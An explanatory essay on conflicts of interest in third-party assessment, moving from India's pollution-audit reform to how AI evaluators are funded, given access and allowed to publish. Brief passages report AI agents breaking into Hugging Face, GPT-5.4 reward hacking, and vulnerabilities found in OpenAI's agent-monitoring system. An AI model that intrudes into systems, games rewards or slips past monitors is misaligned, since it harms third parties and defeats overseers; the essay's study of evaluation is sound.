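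Low prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing proper audits. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the experiment, estimates that a proper audit cost between 20,000 and 40,000 rupees. Audits of textile plants, which made up most of the sample, were at the upper end of that range. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and auditors said that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

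The researchers worked with the regulator to test a new system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 to the new rules, leaving 240 under the old ones. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, which covered the cost of a full audit and a modest profit.
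- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits without warning, usually within days, using the same methods at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate third of auditors received 35,000 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the most accurate third 52,500.

The same colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the reports with independent readings in both groups.

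### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for particulates, the dust and soot from a boiler's chimney. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while re-checks found that 59% did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have picked numbers low enough to pass without looking suspicious.

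The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 80%, or 23 percentage points, which left roughly 6% of readings false. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors. Some bias remained, since 39% of particulate readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with a true share of 14% based on the re-checks.

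The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, was about 150 milligrams per litre instead of 300. Average particulates fell from more than 250 parts per million to less than 200, still above the limit of 150.

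The plants had reason to take accurate reports seriously because the regulator had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of plants in the year before the experiment, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. If it had never punished anyone, better audits might have made the reports more accurate without reducing pollution. More accurate AI assessments would also do little if nobody could act on a bad result.

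### Why it is hard to say which part worked

Every plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment measures their combined effect. With random assignment, a plant could no longer dismiss a strict auditor. The re-checks made lying riskier, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose. Any of these changes might have produced much of the benefit alone, or each might have needed the others. For example, an auditor on a generous fixed fee might still have invented readings if nobody had checked them.

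Duflo and colleagues found evidence that accuracy pay improved reporting further in the second year, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so this finding doesn't come from a random comparison. A larger experiment could have assigned different combinations of the four parts to different plants, but with only 473 plants in this one, the groups would have been small.

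The researchers also tested extra inspections by the regulator's own teams. These raised the average number of inspections from 1.39 to 3.14 a year and more than doubled formal citations for violations. In the preliminary results, pollution fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.26 to a rise of 0.06, so the results don't rule out that extra inspections reduced pollution as much as the audit reform did.

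The new audits were fairly cheap. In their longer report, Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the audit properly cost about $400 more per plant each year, and the re-checks another $180. Using pollution charges from China and Colombia, they valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant. They treat that estimate as tentative, partly because they couldn't measure precisely what the plants spent on cleaning up. They also don't claim to have shown that society was better off overall.

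J-PAL, a research centre that Duflo co-founded, considers it reasonable to assume that adapted versions of the reform would have similar results in other audit markets. The published article is more cautious and says the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries. That caution seems right, because auditors in Gujarat measured pollution from chimneys and waste pipes with standard equipment, and another expert could repeat the measurement a few days later.

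### Where the issuer-pays model survived

| Field | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Main restraint | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits since 2002 | The company's audit committee | The company | PCAOB inspections and limits on other services | Hard to separate from other changes after Enron |
| Credit ratings | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer | Disclosure, limits on dependence and possible rival ratings | Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category when S&P began charging issuers |
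| Mortgage appraisals under the 2009 code | The lender or its agent | The lender or its agent, usually at the borrower's expense | Separation from loan sales staff | 2.1 points more low appraisals, with more rejected loans |
| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | A central fund | Re-checks and accuracy pay | 80% fewer false reports of compliance, and less pollution |

The issuer-pays model has survived partly because few readers want to pay for an assessment that everyone can use once it is public. The party being assessed benefits directly and will pay. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that defends the model, says that independent credit ratings give investors around the world a common standard for comparing debt. A subscription service could offer the same standard, but only its subscribers would see the ratings.

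The party being assessed can pay for the assessment without controlling the assessor. Listed companies fund the PCAOB through a levy, and the Gujarat researchers recommended that a permanent version of their scheme charge the plants. In both cases an official body collects the money, so the assessed party can't withhold it to punish an unfavourable report. Ordinary audit fees lack this protection, which is why American audits also depend on inspections, liability and the threat of losing a licence.

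The restraints cost the least where the assessor's work was cheap to check. In Gujarat, repeating one audit visit in five cost less than half as much as the extra work of doing the audits properly. Rating agencies are harder to discipline because a bad rating may look sound for years. The PCAOB handles a similar problem by examining how auditors did their work, without waiting for a company to collapse. An inspector of AI evaluators could do the same by reviewing test records and repeating a sample of runs, provided the developer kept the model version the evaluators tested.

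## Ways to separate AI evaluators from the developers they assess

Outside evaluators usually need an AI developer to select them, give them access to its models and let them publish, and many also need its money. The table compares five arrangements that divide these powers differently. The first four exist, and the fifth, a pooled fund, is a proposal.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who controls access | Who decides on publication | Main conflict that remains |
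|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | Developer | Developer | Developer | Often the developer, through a right of approval | The evaluator wants more work |
| Unpaid assessment | Developer, by admitting the evaluator | Donors | Developer | Evaluator, after the developer's redactions | The evaluator wants more access, and donors have their own views |
| Government institute | Government and developer, by agreement | Government | Developer, unless a law compels it | Depends on the agreement | Political pressure, and the need for the developer's cooperation |
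| Embedded evaluator | Developer | Developer or donors | Developer, which grants much more of it | Evaluator or developer, depending on the terms | The developer can end the arrangement |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, through the fund | Developer, or an arbitrator with legal powers | Depends on the fund's rules | Developers may gain influence over the fund |

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

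A direct contract is the quickest way for a developer to put specialists to work. Anthropic used one to begin fulfilling a pledge its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made on 12 September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

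Accenture and Anthropic already had another business relationship. The previous December, Anthropic (2025) had announced that they were setting up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and the companies were launching a joint offering for corporate technology chiefs.

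A harsh report from Faculty could make it harder for the rest of Accenture to sell Claude. Faculty may keep its evaluators separate from the consultants, but they all work for the same group. Disclosing only the evaluation fee would miss this conflict, even though sales of Claude could be worth more to Accenture than the fee.

Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on the test. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. A company as large as Accenture could have a big business interest in Claude without depending on it, and so pass. The AI Evaluator Forum sets a stricter test in an open letter, which more than 100 researchers signed on the day of the Accenture announcement. It asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with frontier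 AI companies. Accenture's work with Claude looks like this kind of business, but readers would need to know its value to judge whether it is significant.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest barring evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law bars auditors from selling certain services to audit clients. This rule would not cover Accenture's consulting practice, which sells its advice to Anthropic's customers.

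Accenture will also evaluate other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Because Accenture helps sell Anthropic's products, it would have a reason to judge Anthropic's competitors too harshly.

### Unpaid evaluators and their donors

An evaluator funded by donations has no developer fees to lose, but it still needs the developer's permission to see anything that isn't public. METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies, needed this permission to study a July 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the incident, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

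The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their August report. The researchers also edited it for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

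METR and Redwood added that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside investigators after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. That is a respectable reason for tact, but it pushes an evaluator towards the same leniency as self-interest would, and it did so here even though METR takes no money from developers. Because the two organisations disclosed this influence, readers can take it into account, even if they can't tell which sentences were softened.

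METR showed readers the effect of revisions when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It published one review of the report as it first received it and another that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An appendix described the differences, and METR advised readers to refer to the original review. An evaluator could publish a similar list of the changes it made after a developer's comments, leaving out confidential details.

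Donors can have reasons to prefer one finding. Those who give because they believe AI is very dangerous may favour evaluators who agree, and a worried evaluator may look harder for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who doubt that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR answers that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, which addresses money but not shared opinions or friendships.

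METR's decision to discount GPT-5.4's reward hacking made the model look less capable, which is some evidence against a simple bias towards alarm. But one correction can't show how an organisation chooses its research questions, which is probably where donors have the most influence. Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts harder to identify than financial ones and call for more research on them. In the meantime, they want evaluators to state their value judgements openly and keep a record linking each finding to the evidence and the version of the system they tested.

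Philanthropic funding is also unpredictable and too small to support the number of evaluators the field needs, according to Koivula and Tlaie.

### Government institutes

A government institute does not need fees or donations, and it can report findings directly to officials with the power to act on them. It still needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model unless a law compels access. A government that wants its AI industry to win contracts abroad may also not welcome a damaging report about a leading company, and a new minister can change what an institute studies.

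Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Kalkar and colleagues list political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps as reasons the body that oversees evaluators might be better off outside government. The same problems can affect a government institute that tests models, and salary caps matter a good deal when AI companies compete for the same people.

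Britain's financial regulator can require a bank or other regulated firm to pay for a review by an independent "skilled person", whom either the regulator or the firm appoints. A similar power over AI developers would let a government use outside specialists without employing them all. An AI regulator could decide when an assessment was necessary and what it should cover, but the developer would keep its influence over the evaluator unless the regulator also made the appointment.

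### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator may be paid or unpaid, since the term describes access. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic had said in September that it was discussing such work with METR, which would use its own funding.

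Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies and could leak it. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter, after internal approval. It encourages its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team sees.

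The developer is creating three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- The third, which METR uses, combines employee-like access with similar publication rights to the second.

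METR can therefore publish findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without facing a veto. If it thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so without revealing what Anthropic removed.

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. This gives SecureBio a new reason to keep Anthropic content while reviewing its work. The approval requirement is also hard to reconcile with SecureBio's rule that developers can't redact its results to hide bad findings, unless Anthropic withholds approval only to protect genuine secrets.

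Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is probably that a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't ask them to leave.

Publication rights were still in dispute a few weeks after the companies made their promises. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". As of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people with knowledge of the talks cited by The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

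Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can say whether it made major redactions. The claims about the talks come from anonymous sources, but Anthropic's tiers show that it has so far given full publication rights to some evaluators and not to others.

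An evaluator that works inside two rival developers could carry secrets between them, which is a security problem for the developers. One idea under discussion was to have developers' employees observe embedded teams at work, but observers could make staff less willing to speak frankly, and METR has asked for private interviews. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time, but this would make an evaluator more dependent on a single developer. Separating teams within an evaluator, as METR does, gives some protection against leaks without increasing that dependence, though a small organisation may not have enough people to do it.

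Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements with different evaluators until pooled or government money is available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. This could eventually show whether payment affects findings, if evaluators with different funding had the same access, assessed the same model for the same risk, and published everything.

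### OpenAI's promise and three dismissals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access. Within weeks, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026).

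The three disputed this, alleging that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni wrote that in his exit call he "was told OpenAI no longer trusts me because I was speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In their letter, the three also denied being the source of a press report about security concerns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

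OpenAI answered on 9 October that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, said the company's investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and saw no use in a public back-and-forth. Outsiders therefore can't check which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while helping an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it.

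The dismissals matter to outside evaluators whichever account is right, because documents seldom show everything, so evaluators need staff who will tell them where to look. The three former employees warned of a chilling effect on their colleagues. People who don't know exactly what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less after seeing others lose their jobs. A contract could reduce this uncertainty by listing the subjects employees may discuss without asking first.

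In the same statement, OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. The contract excerpts it had released earlier required assessors to get written approval before publishing. If OpenAI no longer wants approval over full reports, the new contracts will need different wording.

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. But on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. They may have done the work before the dismissals, but its publication shows that OpenAI hadn't blocked every critical report.

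### Paying evaluators from a common fund

In a pooled fund, developers pay but the fund chooses the evaluator. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund to which each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million for each leading company. Anthropic plans to invest at least $200 million a year on average in evaluation capacity, although this may cover much besides assessments.

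An independent non-profit would run the fund, set qualifications for assessors and approve methods. Assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period. They could report interference through a protected channel, and the fund would sanction companies that retaliated. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding.

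Paying evaluators from a pooled fund makes it harder for a developer to punish one of them. Suppose an evaluator gets 60% of its income from one developer under a direct contract. If the developer drops it after a critical report, the evaluator loses that 60% and its rivals lose nothing. Now suppose the evaluator gets all its income from a fund with five equal contributors. If one developer leaves over a critical report, the fund shrinks by 20%, and that loss falls on every evaluator it supports, not only the one that wrote the report.

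A voluntary fund is still vulnerable if several developers leave together, or if they all tell the administrator they prefer lenient assessments. Both risks would be greater if the developers' own industry body set up the fund. An irrevocable trust can help, but it protects only the money already in it. Meta initially put $130 million into such a trust to support six years of work by its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about online content. Meta couldn't take that money back after an unwelcome decision, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

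### A separate fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues (2026) would make the contributions compulsory. Their plan covers independent verification organizations (IVOs), the officially designated evaluators that several American laws and bills now provide for. It would work as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay evaluation fees in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the expected work.
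2. One body decides which IVOs qualify for each kind of work. A fund administrator under the same body, but with separate governance, collects the fees.
3. IVOs bid for an assessment by submitting a plan of how they would carry it out.
4. A committee whose members serve fixed terms checks expertise, staffing and security first, and compares costs only among the bids that pass. If several qualify, it uses rotation or competitive selection. The company can object to an IVO that has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but can't pick a replacement.
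5. The administrator pays when the IVO reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering its evidence. It doesn't need to see the findings.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) couldn't earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. If a company withheld information, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence for a conclusion, so the company wouldn't pass by default. An arbitrator with legal authority would settle disputes over access.

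The fund would have five separate budgets for ordinary assessments, repeat tests and incidents, shared methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto a repeat test. Those tests would follow documented warning signs, whereas the Gujarat researchers repeated pollution readings at random. An evaluator can't avoid a random check but can try to avoid giving warning signs. The plan partly makes up for this weakness by having the oversight body review some randomly chosen assessments.

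To limit capture, neither companies nor IVOs would help govern the administrator. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor would check its accounts every year. These rules make the fund harder to capture than a voluntary fund, though companies could still lobby the legislature that wrote them. Established evaluators might also shape the approved methods to suit themselves, which is a reason to reserve money for newcomers. Kalkar and Chowdhury have a stake in the proposal because they work at Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company that could bid for this work.

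Under this plan, the public would see less than METR can disclose under its agreement with Anthropic. The public would get an assurance statement and anonymous, aggregate findings, while the company and the oversight body would receive the full results. The plan does more to make an evaluator independent than to let outsiders check its reasoning. A legislature could adopt the payment system and still require a redacted report on each assessment.

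Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet. Nobody has set the criteria for certifying AI evaluators or established bodies to certify them.

### Assurance levels and the shortage of evaluators

An independent evaluator can still reach a weak conclusion if it has to take most of its information on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. The second level, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader review of how the company manages risk.

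The top two levels aren't yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. An assessment in which METR has access to Anthropic's internal systems seems closer to the second level than an ordinary test of a finished model, but the level also depends on what METR checks for itself.

To keep auditors independent, the same proposal would require them to disclose financial relationships. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

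These conditions would be hard to meet in a field of a few dozen organisations. If only three could run a serious biological assessment and one had a conflict, a fund would have to choose between the other two, and a developer could predict the result of either choice fairly well. Long cooling-off periods would also keep out some of the people who best understand how developers build and test their models.

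Evaluators could partly work around the shortage by sharing work through subcontracting and consortia, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. Kalkar and colleagues would designate IVOs for particular kinds of assessment and make one lead organisation accountable for each joint project. Large direct contracts such as Accenture's may train more evaluators, and train them faster, than any fund could, but many of those evaluators would learn the job while working for a developer.

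## Whether disclosure should be required

A compulsory fund for evaluators needs institutions that don't exist yet. A legislature could require disclosure much sooner, and the argument for doing so rests on five premises:

1. People rely on AI assessments.
2. A tie between the commissioner and the evaluator can bias the result.
3. Outsiders can't reliably find out about these ties.
4. Disclosure would improve readers' judgement or developers' conduct.
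5. The improvement would be worth more than it cost.

The argument needs all five. Researchers have tested the effect on readers' judgement most directly, and their results are mixed.

### Reliance on the assessments

Kalkar and colleagues argue that current evaluation mostly addresses developers' questions, which is a reason to doubt that many people depend on today's assessments. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how a model will behave in their own work, and they can't learn that from a test of whether it could help build a weapon. If few of them read system cards, requiring disclosure would inform very few people.

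But a small number of readers may rely on these assessments heavily. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that third-party evaluations now appear in many developers' safety frameworks and in the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. An official deciding whether to intervene may have little other evidence. People who have never heard of a system card still depend on that official's judgement if they would be harmed by a biological weapon.

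Customers rely less on coding scores, because they can try the model themselves. A disclosure requirement could therefore start with tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and add any other result that a developer uses publicly to show that its model is safe.

### Bias in honest evaluators

OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on findings, but an evaluator on a flat fee could still be biased, even if they reasonably feel that they have nothing to gain by shading a result. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that people misunderstand conflicts of interest when they imagine a doctor who knows which treatment is best and prescribes another for money. More often, they argue, the best treatment is uncertain and the doctor sincerely comes to favour the profitable one. Much AI risk assessment involves this kind of uncertainty.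 Two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model's help to a novice was substantial, and the hope of repeat work could bias either of them.

The medical evidence fits this account. Sponsored drug trials favour their sponsors' products even though their methods are generally sound. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in AI, but the premise is only that ties can bias a result.

A better objection is that financial ties may be the wrong ones to worry about. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who warn of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and developers' employees share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk. A disclosure form that asked only about fees could make an evaluator look independent even if they had never questioned the developer's view. This is a reason to broaden the form rather than abandon it. It could ask about past jobs, but if a government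 required evaluators to declare their opinions, it would create a worse problem than the one it was trying to solve.

### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

METR and SecureBio already publish their ties to developers. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government department ISED asks every evaluator to disclose its relationship with the developer. If reputable evaluators disclose these ties, readers can treat a failure to disclose as a warning, and a law might seem unnecessary.

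Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* offers experimental support for leaving disclosure to the market. Participants acting as advisers gave clients information about jars of coins, and gained if the clients overestimated the value of a particular jar. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

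Competition works differently in AI assessment than in the experiment, because the evaluator's client is usually the developer. The clients in the experiment used the information themselves, so they had a reason to avoid a misleading adviser, whereas a developer may have a reason to prefer a misleading evaluator.

Nondisclosure has also been too common for readers to treat it as a warning sign. One version of *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how well they explained how the evaluator was chosen and paid. Seventeen scored zero, including reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Some evaluators have since become more open, but a confidentiality clause can stop even a willing evaluator from disclosing, as Epoch's contract for FrontierMath did. A legal duty to disclose could override such a clause.

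### The coin-jar experiments

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) is the best-known evidence against relying on disclosure. It found that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the bias, and that disclosure can make the advice more biased.

Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The experiment involved 147 students, divided into advisers and estimators. The advisers examined each of six jars of coins closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and wrote down their own estimate. They earned more for accurate estimates.

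Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while the others earned more when it was too high. For half of this second group, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. The true average value of the jars was $18.16.

| Average result | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
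|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the average biased suggestion by $4. Cain says advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned the estimator, which he calls moral licensing. He says they may also have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice. Estimators did move about $2.50 further from the advice on average after a disclosure, but this was less than the extra exaggeration and could have been due to chance.

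The average answer in the table was almost exactly right with disclosure, which complicates the result. The students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice raised the average towards the true value, while individual answers became more scattered and less accurate. The fall in estimators' pay also narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

In a second experiment, which avoided the undervaluation problem, 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for all four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested an average of about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice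 significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But Cain reports effects on pay similar to those in the first experiment, where estimators earned less with disclosure than without it.

People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered questions about topics such as the population of the United States, after seeing suggested answers that were 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestions came from someone trying to mislead them in a particular direction, but the warning made no significant difference.

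In a later experiment, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. A developer could apply this in a system card by printing a contractor's estimate of a risk next to one from an evaluator that the developer neither chose nor paid. Without that second estimate, the contractor's disclosure will probably help less.

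### Disagreement over the laboratory evidence

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduces bias under some conditions, and Cain and Banker review three examples. Koch and Schmidt found that it helped when advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised got feedback. Church and Kuang found that it helped when those people could punish bad advice. Sah found that it helped when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first.

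Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for instance, gave advisers a narrow range that contained the true value. An adviser who suggested a number outside it was knowingly giving false advice, and the feedback often exposed this. In Church and Kuang's experiment, anyone who chose to punish bad advice was certain to succeed. Outside a laboratory, a biased adviser can usually excuse bad advice by saying that the question was difficult.

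Cain helped run the original experiments, so he has a stake in defending them. The article declares no conflicts of interest, which shows how much a standard declaration can leave out. His objection still seems right about broad judgements. An evaluator who calls a developer's safeguards "adequate" can defend that word for years, but has less room to defend a score on a fixed set of questions if someone else can repeat the test. Disclosure is therefore more likely to discipline evaluators whose work others can check.

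Sah, Loewenstein and Cain also found that disclosure can pressure people to follow advice they no longer trust, because refusing it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when people could refuse without the adviser seeing. This problem probably matters less for AI, because someone reading a system card at home can already reject its claims without the developer seeing.

### How doctors respond to funding statements

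Doctors reading drug trials resemble the likely readers of AI assessments more than students guessing the value of coins do. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent summaries of invented trials to 503 American internists, of whom 269 responded, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers varied the quality of each trial's methods and whether the summary listed a drug company as the funder, listed the government's National Institutes of Health, or didn't mention funding.

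Naming a company, rather than saying nothing, lowered the odds of a higher rating by 37% for the trial's rigour, 29% for confidence in the results and 32% for willingness to prescribe the drug. The effect was similar for strong and weak trials.

The researchers found this troubling because, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports, they thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, not its funding. An AI evaluator who does excellent work for a developer could suffer the same loss of trust. But some loss of trust is reasonable, because a sponsor can choose a convenient question or omit other results even when the methods look sound. Doctors also still had more confidence in trials with better methods, so sponsors still had a reason to run good ones.

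NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary supporting the doctors' scepticism, mentions an important weakness in the experiment. The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying how doctors respond to funding disclosures, which probably made them pay more attention to the funding than they would at work.

Researchers in two later experiments hid the purpose from participants and found no clear effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, used 75 real summaries of company-funded trials and 354 French general practitioners. Each doctor read one summary and rated their confidence in its conclusion from 0 to 10. Compared with summaries that disclosed neither funding nor conflicts of interest, average confidence was 0.2 points higher for those that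 included the funder's name and 0.4 points lower for those that also included the authors' conflicts. The researchers designed the study to detect only a large effect, and its margin of error allows for a fall of up to 1.3 points when summaries included both.

In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to read a summary of a trial of an invented antipsychotic drug and rate the trial's credibility. They rated it 4.64 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet they strongly agreed (8.0 out of 10) that drug companies can influence results. They also rated a favourable result 0.81 points less credible than an unfavourable one, regardless of who had paid for the trial.

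Together, the three experiments suggest that doctors use funding information when something draws their attention to it and often pass over a line at the bottom of the page. A disclosure in an appendix to a 200-page system card may therefore change very few minds. Placing it beside the result, in the same format every time, would make readers more likely to use it.

### Effects on conduct

Disclosure can be useful even if most readers ignore it. As in medicine, a few specialists could use a record of who funded each assessment to look for patterns that nobody could see in a single system card.

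Developers might also drop a tie they would be embarrassed to report. Cain warns that people sometimes go to considerable expense to avoid the conditions that trigger disclosure. Such avoidance is good if a developer stops employing an evaluator that gets most of its income from that developer, but bad if the developer sends the same fee through a trade association.

Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that SB 53 lacks verification. To support this, it quotes California's report on frontier AI policy, which cites the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort public understanding when evidence is available. The same objection applies to any duty that lets developers report whatever they like, but it is weaker against a duty that gives a regulator a complete list of assessments and a way to check it.

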